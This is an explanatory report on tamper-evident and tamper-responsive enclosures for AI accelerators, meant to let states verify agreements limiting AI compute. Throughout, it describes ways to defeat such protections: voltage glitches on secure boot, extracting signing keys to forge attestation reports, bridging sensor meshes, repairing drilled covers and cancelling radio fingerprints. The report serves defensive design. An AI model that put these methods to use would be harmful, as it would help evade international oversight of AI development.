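# Tamper-resistant enclosures for AI accelerators as a step towards verifying international agreements

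## Why put an AI accelerator in a sealed enclosure?

A tamper-resistant enclosure is a shell that makes it hard to interfere physically with the AI accelerator inside, or at least hard to do so without leaving traces. Makers of cryptographic devices have built such shells for decades to protect secret keys. Since 2024, several researchers have proposed putting them around the chips that train and run AI models, so that governments that distrust one another could agree to limit AI computation and check each other's compliance.

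### The hardware

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of machine learning, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or one of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The term also covers the chip's memory and the board that carries it. Operators of large AI systems rarely use a single accelerator. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, now in full production, is a rack, or cabinet, of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors (CPUs). One version, GIGABYTE's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, is 2.3 metres tall and 60 centimetres wide. Its GPUs sit in 18 compute trays, which are flat drawers each holding four GPUs and two CPUs. Nine more trays hold switches that pass data between the GPUs. When a technician slides a compute tray in, its connectors mate with the rack automatically. The only other attachments are two coolant hoses, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches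 Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*.

The interconnect is the set of links that carry data between accelerators. Each NVIDIA Rubin GPU has 3 terabytes a second of bandwidth to the other GPUs in its rack and 0.45 terabytes a second to the network outside the rack. A 100-megawatt data centre holds about 40,000 of these GPUs in some 555 racks.

Protecting this equipment requires choosing a security boundary, the surface inside which the hardware is safe from physical access. The boundary could surround a chip, a board, a tray, a rack or the entire building. If it surrounded each tray of the Rubin rack, the switches would be outside it, and data passing through them would need encryption.

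### What a state might have to prove

No agreement of this kind exists yet, but there are drafts and proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, describes rules based on a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a violation becomes possible. The threshold can be a total number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP) or a speed, and the parties would have to verify all computing capacity above it. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let countries keep running existing AI services if others can confirm that no dangerous training is going on. According to the paper, this would probably take some mixture of cameras, on-chip mechanisms and on-site inspectors.

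So a state may have to prove that it did not carry out a forbidden training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this, called compute accounting. The state collects verifiable records of everything its chips did, including idle time. It then shows that none of the recorded work contributed to a forbidden training run, and that the records add up to the data centre's full capacity, leaving no unrecorded capacity for a hidden job.

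The obvious way to cheat is to mislabel the work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of a developer who declares that 80 per cent of a site is running finished models for users and 20 per cent is training, while using the whole site for one large training run. With current hardware, the developer might have to hide this for only a few days. The 100-megawatt site above has a peak rate of 7 × 10²⁰ operations a second at 8-bit precision, so it could reach the paper's illustrative limit of 10²⁶ operations in about 40 hours. Real training runs fall well short of the peak rate, but even at a third of it the site would reach the limit in five days.

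### A valid signature from an altered chip

Some accelerators can already make cryptographically signed statements about their own state or activity, which engineers call attestation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how this works on NVIDIA's older H100 GPU. The manufacturer fuses keys into the chip. When the chip starts, secure boot checks that its firmware, the low-level software that runs it, has a valid signature. The chip can then issue a signed report, which a protected part of a CPU verifies. The associated encryption used to cover one GPU at a time, but VentureBeat reports that on the Vera Rubin rack it covers every link among the 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

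Suppose that a state has promised to stay below a threshold, and an inspector asks one of its data centres for a month of these reports. Every report lists only permitted work and has a valid signature. However, technicians have pulled out some of the trays and tampered with the boards. They applied a voltage pulse to some boards at the instant when secure boot checks the firmware, a known attack that can make the check pass wrongly on a chip without defences against it. Those chips now run firmware that under-reports. The technicians also extracted the signing key from other chips, and an ordinary computer now uses it to sign whatever the state would like the inspector to read. The cryptography has worked as designed, but a valid signature shows only that whoever produced the report held the key, so the inspector cannot tell whether the report is true.

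The weak point is physical access. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes attacks in which people with access to the machine undermined the protected areas inside current processors. Petrie and Aarne noted in April 2025 that NVIDIA did not claim its own version of these protected areas was secure against sophisticated physical tampering.

### FlexHEG

The proposal that addresses this gap most fully is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), developed the original concept. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a short memo from August 2024, set two requirements. First, there should be no workable way to bypass the device's checks, even by highly sophisticated tampering, without leaving the chip permanently inoperable. Second, the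 people who make the rules should be able to change them without new hardware. The memo sketched four layers: a secure processor that decides whether a computation complies, inputs that give it information about the computation, tamper detection with a mechanism to disable the chip, and a power source that keeps everything running when mains power is off.

In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report dated 23 August 2024, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed the sketch into an architecture. Its political purpose was to substitute for the trusted third party that international agreements usually lack. They wanted the device to withstand state-level adversaries, but said they did not know how much security was achievable. ARIA commissioned a three-part report that followed in 2025. The overview and the technical volume appeared in April, and the last part, *International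 Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, covers relations between states.

The 2025 version of a flexHEG has two main components. The guarantee processor (previously called the secure processor) is a small auditable chip that observes the accelerator and checks whether agreed rules are being followed. The secure enclosure surrounds this chip, the accelerator and the accelerator's memory, to stop anyone from cutting the connections between them or feeding the guarantee processor false readings.

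The guarantee processor would ideally sit on the path by which data enters and leaves the accelerator. A single accelerator may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplication, and the traffic between accelerators is needed to reveal what larger job it belongs to. To count operations across a cluster, the processors must also avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends the answer back. If each guarantee processor kept a single running total and added whatever total arrived with the data, the first would now record 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each processor keep a separate entry for every accelerator that contributed to the data and send the whole list along with its output. They estimate that the list would take up roughly 30 megabytes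 for a million accelerators. The processors can then reduce the list to one signed claim that a given model took fewer than an agreed number of operations, which keeps the exact count and the training method private.

All of this works only if every device in the chain is intact. In the communication scheme that Petrie and Aarne outline, an attacker who compromises a single node gains keys that let them read or forge messages from the nodes that send data to it.

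Petrie and Aarne nonetheless treat the processor and the enclosure as separate engineering projects, because this makes each easier to design and deploy, and because different parties may sometimes need to make them. The processor can also be open source, which would help people trust it, because it is simple and contains none of the accelerator designer's trade secrets. Auditors can then compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. Makers of physical protection, by contrast, commonly rely on keeping their methods secret. To protect the owner, Petrie and colleagues propose in the 2025 overview that the circuits that detect and respond to tampering would be self-contained, so that nobody could trigger them remotely through the guarantee processor.

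Between 2024 and 2025, the proposals became less ambitious in ways that affect the enclosure. The memo had suggested that chip registries and human inspections might be unnecessary because each chip would enforce the rules itself. In the 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues judged that relying on flawless hardware in this way could not be justified for a technology that had not been widely used. They wrote that early versions would probably need occasional physical inspection, and therefore a register of each device's owner and location. Permanent disablement became optional. In the talk *flexHEG*, Davidad keeps to the stricter standard that a device someone slices open should "fail bricked", leaving it useless for computing and its data inaccessible.

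### Evident, resistant, responsive

Whether an enclosure has to meet that standard depends on what it does about an intruder. The literature describes this with several terms that are easy to confuse.

A tamper-evident enclosure leaves signs of intrusion that a later inspection or measurement can detect. The simplest example is a seal across the lid of a tray. The seal does not keep anyone out, and breaking it triggers no immediate response.

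A tamper-resistant enclosure is hard to penetrate. An attacker needs time, skill and equipment to get in, but may leave no sign of having done so. People also use "tamper-resistant" loosely for all these enclosures.

A tamper-responsive enclosure detects intrusion as it happens and responds immediately. It may erase the keys and other secrets inside (zeroization) or permanently disable the accelerator. It needs sensors that run continuously, and usually a battery in case someone disconnects the power.

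One box can combine these properties, and some designs fall in between. Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure that derives its secret key from random irregularities in its wall, a physical unclonable function (PUF), so that damaging the wall also corrupts the key. The 2024 interim report and the 2025 overview also use the term "tamper-proof" for enclosures, which is best read as an aspiration.

### Secret and open cheating

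How much protection an agreement needs depends on the kind of adversary it faces. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to escape detection, while an overt adversary is willing to break the agreement openly.

For verifying past use, Petrie and Aarne treat states as covert adversaries, reasoning that a state that defects openly has made verification pointless. Tamper evidence may then be enough, because a state that fears being caught has reason not to tamper. If every tray in the hall with the altered boards had carried a good seal, the technicians could still have opened the trays and taken the keys, and the forged reports would have passed for a while. But the next inspector to examine those trays would have found the damage, and the state would have had to explain it.

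The argument holds only if somebody inspects and the parties can tolerate learning of a violation late. It also works better against large-scale cheating than against the opening of a few devices, which an owner might report as lost. A state acting covertly is still a formidable opponent. Petrie and Aarne think that it could assign hundreds of specialists to defeating the enclosure, and that if it helped design the enclosure, it might build in a weakness, for instance to a particular kind of laser attack.

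A guarantee about future use is harder to secure. Suppose the state has promised to keep its chips below the threshold for five years, and the guarantee processors block any larger job. In the second year it renounces the agreement, sends the inspectors home and assigns thousands of engineers to remove the processors. Broken seals no longer matter to the state, because it is breaking the agreement openly. The guarantee holds only if each accelerator stops working before the engineers can reach its guarantee processor, and that requires a tamper-responsive enclosure. Even then, a state that can manufacture chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing new ones without enclosures, as Petrie and colleagues concede in the overview.

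AI computation can be verified without a sealed enclosure around each accelerator. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes tapping every data line between a data centre and the outside world and recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the traffic, which an auditor could later compare with the declared work. The design needs no processor that both sides trust, but it assumes physical monitoring of the whole facility to rule out hidden cables or transmitters. The security boundary is therefore the building rather than each accelerator's enclosure.

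The enclosure is a milestone for flexHEG because other parts of the design assume the physical protection it is meant to provide. In Petrie and Aarne's development plan, the guarantee processor needs physical security from the enclosure project, and the system for logging computations needs the guarantee processor.

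## How does an enclosure detect that someone is breaking in?

An enclosure detects an intruder by measuring a physical property of its wall or interior and comparing the result with a reading taken when the enclosure was intact. The main candidates are the resistance of fine wires in the wall, the capacitance between them, and the pattern of radio waves inside a metal case. Heat, vibration and electrical noise also change all of these readings, so much of the engineering goes into distinguishing those changes from the ones an attack causes.

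### Battery-backed meshes

The traditional method uses a sensor mesh, a dense pattern of fine conductors in the enclosure wall. A circuit inside the enclosure continuously monitors the mesh, usually by measuring its resistance. When a drill cuts a conductor, the resistance jumps and the circuit erases the device's cryptographic keys. The keys are stored in volatile memory, which needs power to hold its contents. This makes erasure almost instant, and it means the keys are also lost if all power fails, so an attacker can't extract them.

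The width of the tracks determines the smallest hole that the mesh is sure to detect. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) explains that if overlapping layers leave no gap visible from above, a hole twice as wide as a track must cut one. If there are gaps as wide as the tracks, the hole has to be three times as wide as a track. A payment-industry test requirement specifies tracks about 0.15 millimetres wide, which corresponds to a hole of about 0.3 millimetres when there are no gaps.

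One IBM cryptographic module has a mesh of about this fineness. Its tracks zigzag across four layers of a flexible envelope that wraps around the whole circuit board. An opaque resin that is hard to remove covers the envelope. The layout differs from one device to the next, so an attacker cannot map one device and reuse the map on another. An HP module has a much coarser mesh, with tracks a millimetre wide in a single loop.

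An attacker can defeat a resistance mesh in two ways. They can measure the resistance of a track and bridge it with a matching resistor, so that the reading looks normal. They can also slip a tool between the tracks, because the reading changes only if a track is damaged. Capacitance, the ability of two conductors to store charge between them, is harder to fake because the values are tiny and shift when any object comes near the conductors.

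The battery causes most of the practical problems. It has to power the monitoring circuit from the day the factory arms it, including during storage and transport. If the battery runs out, the keys are lost and nobody can be sure that the device is still intact. Transport also exposes the device to more heat, cold and vibration than normal use, which makes false alarms more likely. Manufacturers therefore tend to send these modules by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs. The IBM module's specified operating range was only 10 to 35 °C.

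A battery also supplies little power, which Obermaier and Immler (2018) argue in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* is at odds with sensitive measurement. The capacitance circuit they later built with colleagues draws about 0.6 watts on average, or about 5 kilowatt-hours a year, which is roughly what ninety laptop batteries hold. A simpler circuit can run on far less power, but it makes cruder checks.

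An accelerator in a working data centre has mains power nearly all the time, so its battery would only have to cover shipping, storage and outages. The battery problem is therefore smaller than it is for a module that may sit on a shelf for a year, but it remains because the data centre's owner is the suspected attacker and can turn the mains off.

### A cover that supplies the key

The alternative is to derive the key from the wall itself, using a physical unclonable function (PUF), so that no battery is needed. The cover that Immler and colleagues built is the best-documented example. An earlier design, *B-TREPID* (2018), used a similar mesh in an envelope but needed a customised manufacturing process. The later cover uses ordinary flexible circuit board, which many factories can make.

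The cover is 14 centimetres square and about a quarter of a millimetre thick. One layer carries 16 transmitting electrodes, and the layer beneath carries 16 receiving electrodes. Each electrode is a long folded track 0.1 millimetres wide. Copper shields on both sides keep out interference. Every transmitter crosses every receiver, which gives 256 sensor nodes, each consisting of about 1,800 overlaps. Etching leaves slightly different edges each time, so each node's capacitance differs a little, and unpredictably, from its neighbour's.

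The random part is only about a thousandth of the total. To isolate it, the circuit drives two neighbouring transmitters with the same sine wave in opposite phase and measures the current that arrives at one receiver. Suppose that one node has capacitance C and the other has C + ΔC. For a wave of amplitude V and angular frequency ω, the current is

jωV·C − jωV·(C + ΔC) = −jωV·ΔC

where j stands for a phase shift of a quarter cycle. The common part cancels and only the difference ΔC remains. Working in pairs turns the 256 nodes into 128 readings.

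Each time the device starts, it goes through the following steps:

1. The circuit sends a signal along every electrode to look for breaks and short circuits.
2. It measures the 128 differences, ten times each to average out noise. This takes about 0.4 seconds.
3. It subtracts the average of each group of 16 readings that share a pair of transmitters. This removes most of the effect of temperature and of uneven manufacturing across the sheet.
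4. It sorts each result into one of 40 intervals, and the interval's label becomes one symbol of the response.
5. An error-correcting code repairs the few symbols that have slipped into another interval since the factory first measured the cover. It uses helper data that the factory stored in the device. The corrected response yields the key.
6. The key decrypts and authenticates the device's firmware and other secrets. If the cover has changed too much, the key comes out wrong and the secrets stay unreadable.

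Narrower intervals in step 4 yield a longer key and react to smaller damage, but noise is more likely to push readings across their edges. Immler and colleagues express readings in "points" of about 0.013 femtofarads, over a range of 20,000 points. Averaged noise has a standard deviation of 39 points. They allowed 3.29 standard deviations on each side for noise, plus 130 points on each side for temperature, which gives a width of 2 × 3.29 × 39 + 2 × 130, or about 517 points. They chose a width of roughly 500 points, which divides the range into 40 intervals.

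Across 115 measured covers, the capacitance differences had a standard deviation of about 30 femtofarads, against 1.7 femtofarads of noise in a single reading, so the covers were easy to tell apart. At a steady temperature, a cover could supply about 665 bits of entropy, the measure of how unpredictable the key is. With wider intervals to allow for temperature changes, a cautious estimate is 3.46 bits per reading, or about 440 bits in total. That is ample for a cryptographic key, but security depends on how many of those bits a hole destroys.

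### Drilling and repairing the cover

The cover was designed to detect holes 0.3 millimetres across. When Immler and colleagues drilled such holes, each one cut at least one electrode in each layer and spoiled at least 23 of the 128 readings. On one cover, 47 readings changed. With 23 readings spoiled, an attacker who knew all the others would still have to guess about 80 bits, which is impractical. Given the mesh's geometry, a 0.2-millimetre hole must also break an electrode, but a 0.1-millimetre hole might miss them all.

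Repairs were a more serious threat. Immler and colleagues drilled a 5-millimetre hole, large enough to hold a probe over the chip, and reconnected the severed electrodes with very thin copper wire. Eighteen readings were still wrong, so an attacker would have to guess about 62 bits. After a repair to a 0.3-millimetre hole, only eight were wrong, which left about 28 bits, or some 200 million possibilities. A computer can try those quickly. The team accepts that an attacker could do this, although it knows of no way to exploit the system through so small a hole.

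A second measurement exposed both repairs. The circuit can measure each node's total capacitance as well as the differences, and the repaired nodes stood out clearly from the average. So the cover detected the attack, but it relied on a check by the monitoring circuit rather than on the loss of the key. This protection is weaker because it fails if an attacker can disable the check.

Some of the tests favoured the attacker. The team switched off the check for broken electrodes, and for the 5-millimetre hole they reconnected the inner layer before mounting the cover, which a real attacker could not do. In other respects the tests were easier on the cover than an attack by a well-equipped laboratory would be. For example, the team did not try patching the hole with a piece cut from another cover, because they lacked a suitable laser.

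### When error correction helps the attacker

The code that corrects errors caused by temperature changes can also correct errors caused by drilling. If it can repair ten wrong symbols and temperature has caused only two, an attacker can cause eight more without being detected. Immler and colleagues point out that an attacker would therefore work at the temperature at which the factory first measured the cover.

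Their temperature test may have understated the problem, because their allowance of 130 points came from the readings of one pair of electrodes. Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022), in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, re-examined the measurements from these covers and found much more drift between 20 and 60 °C. Most readings moved by up to 700 points and the worst by 1,500, even after the circuit had subtracted the group averages. With intervals 500 points wide, a shift of 700 always moves a reading into a different interval. A code strong enough to correct such shifts might also correct many of the changes caused by drilling.

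Garb and colleagues borrow from the theory of wiretapping, which shows that a sender can keep a message secret if the eavesdropper's line is noisier than the intended receiver's. Here the intact cover corresponds to the receiver's line and the drilled cover to the eavesdropper's. The code mixes random symbols with the secret so that a decoder can tolerate ordinary noise and heat, but the extra errors from a drill hole leave it with too little information to recover the secret. In simulations, an attacker with a drilled cover still lacked 100 bits of a 306-bit secret. The result applies to holes of 0.25 to 0.3 millimetres. Lasers can make smaller holes, which Garb and colleagues say require other defences, such as a casing too thick for a fine probe to reach through.

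The scheme also makes shipping easier. The key comes from a random number generator and the helper data ties it to the cover, so the device can adopt a new key and new helper data if the cover changes slightly in transit. *FORTRESS* (Garb, Obermaier and Ferres, 2021) includes this re-enrolment in its design for a complete hardware security module (HSM), a protected computer that stores and uses cryptographic keys. The design combines the envelope with an embedded sensor chip and a procedure for the device's whole life, including shipment. Re-enrolment needs careful control because anyone who could trigger it after drilling a hole would make the device accept the damaged cover as intact. Under an AI agreement, the accelerator's owner could not be allowed to trigger re-enrolment alone.

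### Attacks on a running device

A PUF that the device reads only at power-on also cannot reveal a break-in while the device is running. Suppose an accelerator has started normally and its key is in memory. An attacker then drills through the wall and puts a probe on a data line. The hole ruins the key for the next start, but the device derives the key only when it starts, and a machine in a data centre might run for months without a restart. In the meantime the attacker can copy secrets or feed the guarantee processor false readings.

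Deriving the key more often would not be enough. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each derivation might take seconds, whereas active sensing can respond in closer to milliseconds. They suggest using both methods. The report *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likewise describes a PUF enclosure that protects the device while it is off. Once on, the device could keep probing the enclosure.

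The cover that Immler and colleagues built already works this way. After start-up, the circuit keeps testing the electrodes for breaks and repeating the capacitance measurements. It raises the alarm if any difference in capacitance moves too far from its start-up value, which would catch a slow attack, or changes too much between consecutive measurements, which would catch a sudden one. It also checks that each node's total capacitance stays within 15 per cent of the average. Measuring all the differences once takes about 38 milliseconds without averaging, and the test for broken electrodes is much faster.

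An attacker might try to cut the alarm line before it can carry an alarm. To guard against this, the monitoring circuit sends the rest of the device a continuous "heartbeat" signal whose frequency varies at random. If the heartbeat stops, the device erases its secrets.

A batteryless cover cannot detect a break-in while the power is off. The break-in permanently damages the cover's wall, so the device will not start afterwards, but nothing inside can respond while it is happening. An owner who unplugs a tray before opening it therefore loses the keys but keeps an undamaged accelerator. That may be acceptable for verifying past use, but it is a strong reason to keep a battery if the enclosure must support a guarantee about future use.

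### Radio waves in a metal case

Meshes and covers suit a single circuit board but are difficult to extend to a whole server. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch et al., preprint 2021, published 2022) tested a method for larger cases. One antenna inside the metal case transmits radio waves and another receives them. The waves reflect off every surface in their path, so the strength of the received signal at each frequency forms a fingerprint of the interior. Opening the lid, moving a cable or pushing in a metal object changes the fingerprint.

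To make the attacks repeatable, the team used a robot that lowered metal needles between 0.1 and 2 millimetres thick through ready-made holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the system detected even the thinnest needle once it was 16 millimetres inside.

Detecting a needle in a working server was harder, because the server's fans and changing temperature also affect the signal. The team ran one for ten days, switching its processors between idle and full load, while the robot repeatedly inserted a 1-millimetre needle 40 millimetres deep. Beforehand, they had recorded 300 normal readings and discarded the 30 per cent of frequencies that fluctuated most. They then set the alarm threshold just high enough to produce no false alarms. A laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 holes, depending on the day. Radio chips costing less than five dollars each detected it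 at 90 to 108.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. The lid had 170 holes through which a needle could enter the server, and the 117 all lay in the region that the antennas covered well. Elsewhere the needle had little effect on the signal, so detecting it there would require more antennas. Detection is also poor within about a quarter of a wavelength of the walls, or roughly 1 to 4 centimetres at these frequencies. A server's main board usually lies near the bottom of the case, so an attacker could exploit this weakness by coming from below. The team chose the alarm threshold so that the ten days of data would contain no false alarms, so the zero does not show how often false alarms would occur in the following year.

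The needles were also all metal, which reflects radio waves most strongly. Staat and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use a plastic needle carrying a wire less than 0.05 millimetres thick, but they did not test this. Radio sensing still needs a battery, because the monitor has to run all the time and the device must treat any loss of power as a possible intrusion.

Radio detection is convenient because it can be added to existing servers and lets an authorised technician open the case, close it and record a new reference. A mesh that wraps around the device cannot be opened and resealed in this way.

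The original study assumed that an attacker could not predict how a needle would change the signal. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025). An attacker with an exact copy of the machine could measure the needle's effect and then transmit a signal that cancels it. A state that owns thousands of servers of the same model would have many close copies to practise on, though no two are exactly alike.

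One defence is a panel of 64 small reflectors inside the case, each of which can either flip the phase of the wave it reflects or leave it unchanged. The device sets the panel at random and keeps the setting secret, so an attacker doesn't know which signal to cancel and has to target an average of the possible signals. In calculations based on measurements from a desktop computer, fewer than 10 per cent of intrusions went undetected at the frequencies where the panel had most influence. That is a large improvement on a system that an attacker can blind completely, but an attacker who needs to get in only once still has a noticeable chance of success.

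### Sensors for attacks that leave the wall intact

Some attacks do not disturb the wall. Every enclosure needs a power supply, and an attacker can send a voltage pulse along the cable, like the one that defeated secure boot in the altered data centre. The usual countermeasure is a sensor that monitors the supply voltage. Petrie and Aarne also list sensors for radiation, lasers, temperature and the rate at which temperature changes. Temperature matters partly because memory chips hold their contents for longer after the power goes off if they are very cold. A light sensor inside an opaque enclosure is a simple way to detect an opening, but it will not detect an attacker who works in the dark.

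Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading such sensors around the enclosure and letting each one trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot disable them all at a single point. But every additional sensor can also cause false alarms.

Shaygan Tabar and colleagues cite work that detects intrusion by measuring the electrical impedance of the data lines on a circuit board, which changes when somebody attaches a probe. A more unusual idea, which Staat and colleagues credit to Götte and Scheuermann, is the "inertial" hardware security module (HSM). It rotates constantly at more than 500 revolutions a minute, which makes it very hard to reach with a tool.

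### Where to set the alarm

Each of these sensors needs a threshold, the size of change that sets off the alarm. Suppose readings from an intact case vary between 0 and 3, and a needle produces readings between 2 and 8. A threshold of 2 catches every needle but sometimes sets off the alarm when nobody is tampering. Raising it to just above 3 prevents these false alarms but misses needles that register between 2 and 3. If a fan then raises the intact readings to as high as 6, the designer has to choose between constant false alarms and missing most needles.

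Shaygan Tabar and colleagues measured almost exactly this by inserting a needle 0.3 millimetres thick at 250 places in a desktop computer, with the fan off and then on, using only a narrow band of radio frequencies. The first three rows of the table are averages over 50 random settings of the reflector panel. For the last row, they chose a setting that minimised the fan's effect on the signal.

| Fan | Threshold | Panel setting | False alarms | Missed needles |
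|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Set with fan off | Random | 0% | 24% |
| On | Set with fan off | Random | 83% | 7% |
| On | Raised to allow for fan | Random | 0% | 77% |
| On | Raised to allow for fan | Chosen to suppress fan | 0% | 23% |

The false-alarm column gives the share of readings from the untouched computer that crossed the threshold. Raising the threshold removed the false alarms, but the system then missed the needle at about 190 of the 250 places, up from about 60. Reducing the noise works better, as the last row shows. A wider band of frequencies also helps. In another test, which used a fixed panel setting, the system found the needle at all 250 places with 7 gigahertz of bandwidth, but missed it at 77 per cent of them with its best narrow band.

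The number of enclosures makes the choice harder. The 100-megawatt site from the previous section has roughly 10,000 compute trays. If each tray had its own enclosure, and each enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years, the site would have about 1,000 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day. A real intrusion could easily be mistaken for another false alarm. To show with 95 per cent confidence that each enclosure gave no more than one false alarm every ten years, a test would need about 30 tray-years without a false alarm, for example 360 trays for a month. The longest radio test described here used one server for ten days.

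## What should happen when tampering is detected?

When the sensors detect an intrusion, the enclosure can do anything from logging the event to destroying the accelerator. A harsher response deters a more determined adversary, but it also makes a false alarm more expensive. The table lists the main options in order of severity. A real design would probably combine several.

| Response | What the owner still has | Whom it deters |
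|---|---|---|
| Record the event | A working accelerator and its keys | A covert adversary, if an inspector later reads the record |
| Stop sending an "all OK" signal | A working accelerator and its keys | A covert adversary, if somebody investigates the silence |
| Erase the keys | A working accelerator that cannot sign reports | A covert adversary that wants to forge reports, or a thief who wants secrets |
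| Lock the device | An accelerator that will not run until an authorised party releases it | An owner without a good laboratory |
| Disable the accelerator permanently | Scrap | An overt adversary that wants to keep using the accelerator |

### Logs and missing signals

The nShield Connect, a commercial hardware security module (HSM), logs tampering events using its own clock. According to Entrust's *Physical security of the nShield Connect*, customers should examine the unit after an alarm and can reset it to its factory state if they find no signs of tampering. They then need a minimum number of administrator cards to restore the keys. Customers can also switch off the tamper detection, although Entrust tells them not to unless the support staff ask.

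This procedure assumes that the owner is honest and wants to know about a break-in. Under an AI agreement, the owner is the one suspected of tampering, so somebody else would have to read the log, judge the damage and keep the cards. An intruder who reaches the log might also be able to delete the record of the break-in.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator should frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that somebody should investigate any accelerator that misses one. Cutting a cable then sets off the alarm instead of suppressing it, as with the heartbeat signal inside the capacitive cover. To prevent anyone from faking the signal, the device would have to sign it with a key that it loses when someone breaks in.

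A device may go silent because of a power cut or a faulty network card rather than tampering. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that devices log when they were on and off, and that owners explain any gaps at the next inspection. This would make it harder to secretly power down a device to open it.

### Erasing the keys

Zeroization protects secrets even if nobody is monitoring the device. In the design that Petrie and colleagues outline, the tamper response wipes all secret information from the accelerator and the guarantee processor, including the private key with which the device signs claims about its use.

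Erasing the key before the technicians reach it prevents the forgery described earlier, because they then have nothing to sign false reports with. The opened chip also can no longer sign genuine reports of its work. Under compute accounting, every chip without a key leaves a gap in the records that the state has to explain.

Zeroization does much less against an overt adversary, because an accelerator needs its signing key to prove what it has done but can multiply matrices without it. Suppose the state with the 100-megawatt site renounces the agreement and opens every tray. It loses the signing keys of its 40,000 GPUs but keeps the GPUs. Once its engineers have bypassed the guarantee processors, the site can again run training jobs of any size.

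The manufacturer could encrypt something the accelerator needs to run, such as its firmware or the finely tuned settings of its circuits. Breaking the enclosure would destroy the decryption key, so the accelerator could not start. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would stop a sophisticated attacker, who could unlock all of their devices after obtaining the firmware once. A single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

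If every device has its own signing key, stealing one key compromises only that device. But thousands of accelerators of the same model can run the same firmware, so one leaked copy could make them all work again. Giving each chip its own settings would help only until the attacker learned how to tune them.

Petrie and colleagues also describe a makeshift response for early systems, in which the device wipes the data it needs to start up. This kind of "bricking" leaves the silicon undamaged, so anyone who has a copy of the data and a way to write it back may be able to revive the chip.

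### Locking the device

A lock stops the accelerator from running until an authorised party releases it. Under an international agreement, releasing the lock could require cards from several governments. Some chipmakers already sell hardware with graded responses to tampering. Silicon Labs' *anti tamper* page describes hardware that detects an opened case or a voltage glitch and can escalate its response up to permanently disabling the device.

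With a lock, a false alarm causes only downtime. However, some component has to enforce the lock, and if that component is the guarantee processor, an attacker who is already inside the enclosure can attack it too.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes an alternative that builds about 10,000 small security blocks into the chip itself. Each block checks for a valid licence and switches off essential circuits if there isn't one, so an attacker would have to get past thousands of blocks on every chip. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all of them together would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

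These blocks, however, are spread across the surface of the chip with no protective boundary around them. A guarantee processor in an enclosure is easier to protect physically, but an attacker who defeats it defeats the whole system. Designers could use both, but only in new chips, because they can't add the blocks to existing ones.

### Disabling the accelerator permanently

Guarantees about future use need a response that ruins the accelerator before an attacker reaches the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this.

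The simplest response is over-voltage. Capacitors charge during normal operation and, when tampering is detected, discharge into the accelerator to burn out vulnerable circuits. This requires additions to the board but no change to the main chip, so Petrie and Aarne consider it a good option for existing hardware.

An antifuse is a tiny connection inside the chip that starts open and closes permanently when it receives a high voltage. A designer can spread thousands or millions of antifuses through the chip and make the chip work only when they are in a particular pattern, so closing large numbers of them at once leaves it useless. Petrie and Aarne consider this highly effective, but the antifuses have to be designed into the chip from the start.

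The most experimental option is a reactive material such as nanothermite, which produces intense local heat and physically destroys parts of the chip. It needs specialised materials and complex manufacturing, so it would be harder to add to existing boards than over-voltage protection.

All three methods need energy at the moment of the attack, and the owner controls the mains supply. Capacitors gradually lose their charge when the power is off. Unless a battery keeps them charged, the device has to fire before they become too weak, so a long power cut would destroy the hardware.

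### Explosive tests on a GPU

Public evidence on how to respond to tampering is limited. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that there is little evidence of tamper-proofing succeeding in practice. One of the few published experiments on destroying an AI accelerator was presented in *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a talk at the August 2025 Security BSides conference in Las Vegas. The talk argues that physical destruction gives a stronger guarantee than zeroization, and that commercial explosives would be cheaper and better proven than custom-made reactive materials.

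Licensed specialists tested explosives on the NVIDIA P100, an older data-centre GPU, in eight trials. The explosion destroyed the chip in four trials and knocked it loose in one. In the other three, the chip survived or the effect was unclear. The outcome depended heavily on the placement of the explosive.

The trials show that a small explosive can destroy a GPU chip, but they provide little evidence of its reliability. They were a search for an arrangement that worked, and the talk reports only one trial of each arrangement. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a response fails less than once in a hundred times would take about 300 successes in a row. The trials also did not connect the explosive to a tamper sensor, which the talk leaves to future work.

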